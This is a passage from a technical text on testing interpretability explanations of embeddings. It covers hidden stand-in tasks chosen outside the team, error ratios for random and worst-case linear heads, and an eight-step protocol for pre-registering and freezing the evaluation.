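Testing whether an explanation is widely useful requires tasks, and substitutes can be used when the real ones are unknown. The test is fair only if the people who make the explanation don't know the substitute tasks. Otherwise they may unintentionally choose a dictionary size or write names that suit those tasks. At the message company, a colleague outside the team could choose 20 properties from its records, such as whether the customer later left, which product the message concerned and whether a refund followed, and keep the properties and their labels hidden from the team. The colleague would train a head for each property on the original embeddings only after the team had fixed the dictionary, the names and the pass marks.

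For each head, the team reports how much of the score the named features explain, how large the error term is, and how often a decision changes when the reconstruction replaces the embedding. The team should also put a random dictionary through the same steps. Even if all 20 stand-in tasks pass, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. This figure assumes that later tasks resemble a random draw from the same source as the stand-ins, which nobody can check in advance.

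Deshpande shows how to run such a test without tuning it to the evaluation data. Deshpande decided in advance to choose the smallest weight on the new loss that reduced distortion by at least 10 per cent and raised reconstruction error by no more than 1 per cent. Deshpande applied this rule to one stretch of text, froze the setting and then evaluated it on another. For the later test of GPT-2's output, an early diagnostic had already used a reserved stretch, so Deshpande settled the margin, sample size and method of analysis, then ran the final test on a fresh stretch.

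Randomly drawn heads need no labels, so an analyst can test thousands. Let C be the covariance matrix of the embeddings and E that of the reconstruction errors. For a linear head with weights w, the variance of the error as a share of the score's variance is

wᵀEw / wᵀCw.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the explanation left out 10 per cent of the embedding's variance. But for heads whose weights point in random directions, it leaves out an average of 25 per cent of the variance in the head's output. For about one head in five it leaves out more than half, and for the worst head it leaves out 100 per cent. All of these figures belong in the report because they describe the same explanation.

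Random heads are less informative in 3,072 dimensions because each one mixes all the dimensions, so their results tend to be similar and hardly any come near the worst case. The analyst should therefore add heads that separate one cluster of messages from the rest, which is closer to what real tasks do. The analyst can also calculate the worst linear head directly, as the w that maximises the ratio above. Deshpande did something similar for newly trained heads and found that every group of 128 tokens had some targets for which the new loss was clearly worse.

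### A protocol

The order below puts the steps that can invalidate later ones first.

1. Write down each claim, the measure that will test it and the result that would count as a failure. Set aside inputs that nobody will use to build the explanation.
2. Have someone outside the team choose the stand-in tasks and keep them secret. Include a few that seem unrelated to what the encoder's makers had in mind.
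3. Train the dictionary several times from different starting points, along with random baselines. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their frozen versions on the same data and comparing each measure separately, not giving a single verdict. Mark the features that don't recur.
4. Write the descriptions and score them on new, randomly chosen inputs with F1 or correlation. Add near misses, and score the baselines' features in the same way.
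5. Mask the input parts that the explanation ranks highest and compare the result with random masks of the same size and shape. Use at least one measure that played no part in making the explanation.
6. Freeze everything, including the number of features that a reader will see.
7. Open the stand-in tasks once. Report every task, the average and the worst, and then the results for random heads and for the worst linear head.
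8. If the explanation fails and the team changes it, use new hidden tasks for the next test.

An explanation of single dimensions can be checked without the dictionary in the third step, but the check needs a random rotation of the embedding as its baseline. Checking a similarity map requires only the masking and hidden-task steps, because the map contains no names.

Testing an explanation on stand-in tasks can't establish that it covers a task unlike all of them, however many are used. The protocol also can't prove that the embedding lacks a piece of information. If no feature reveals a customer's native language, for example, that information may be in the error term or spread over many features. Even a failed probe rules out only the kinds of pattern it could have found.
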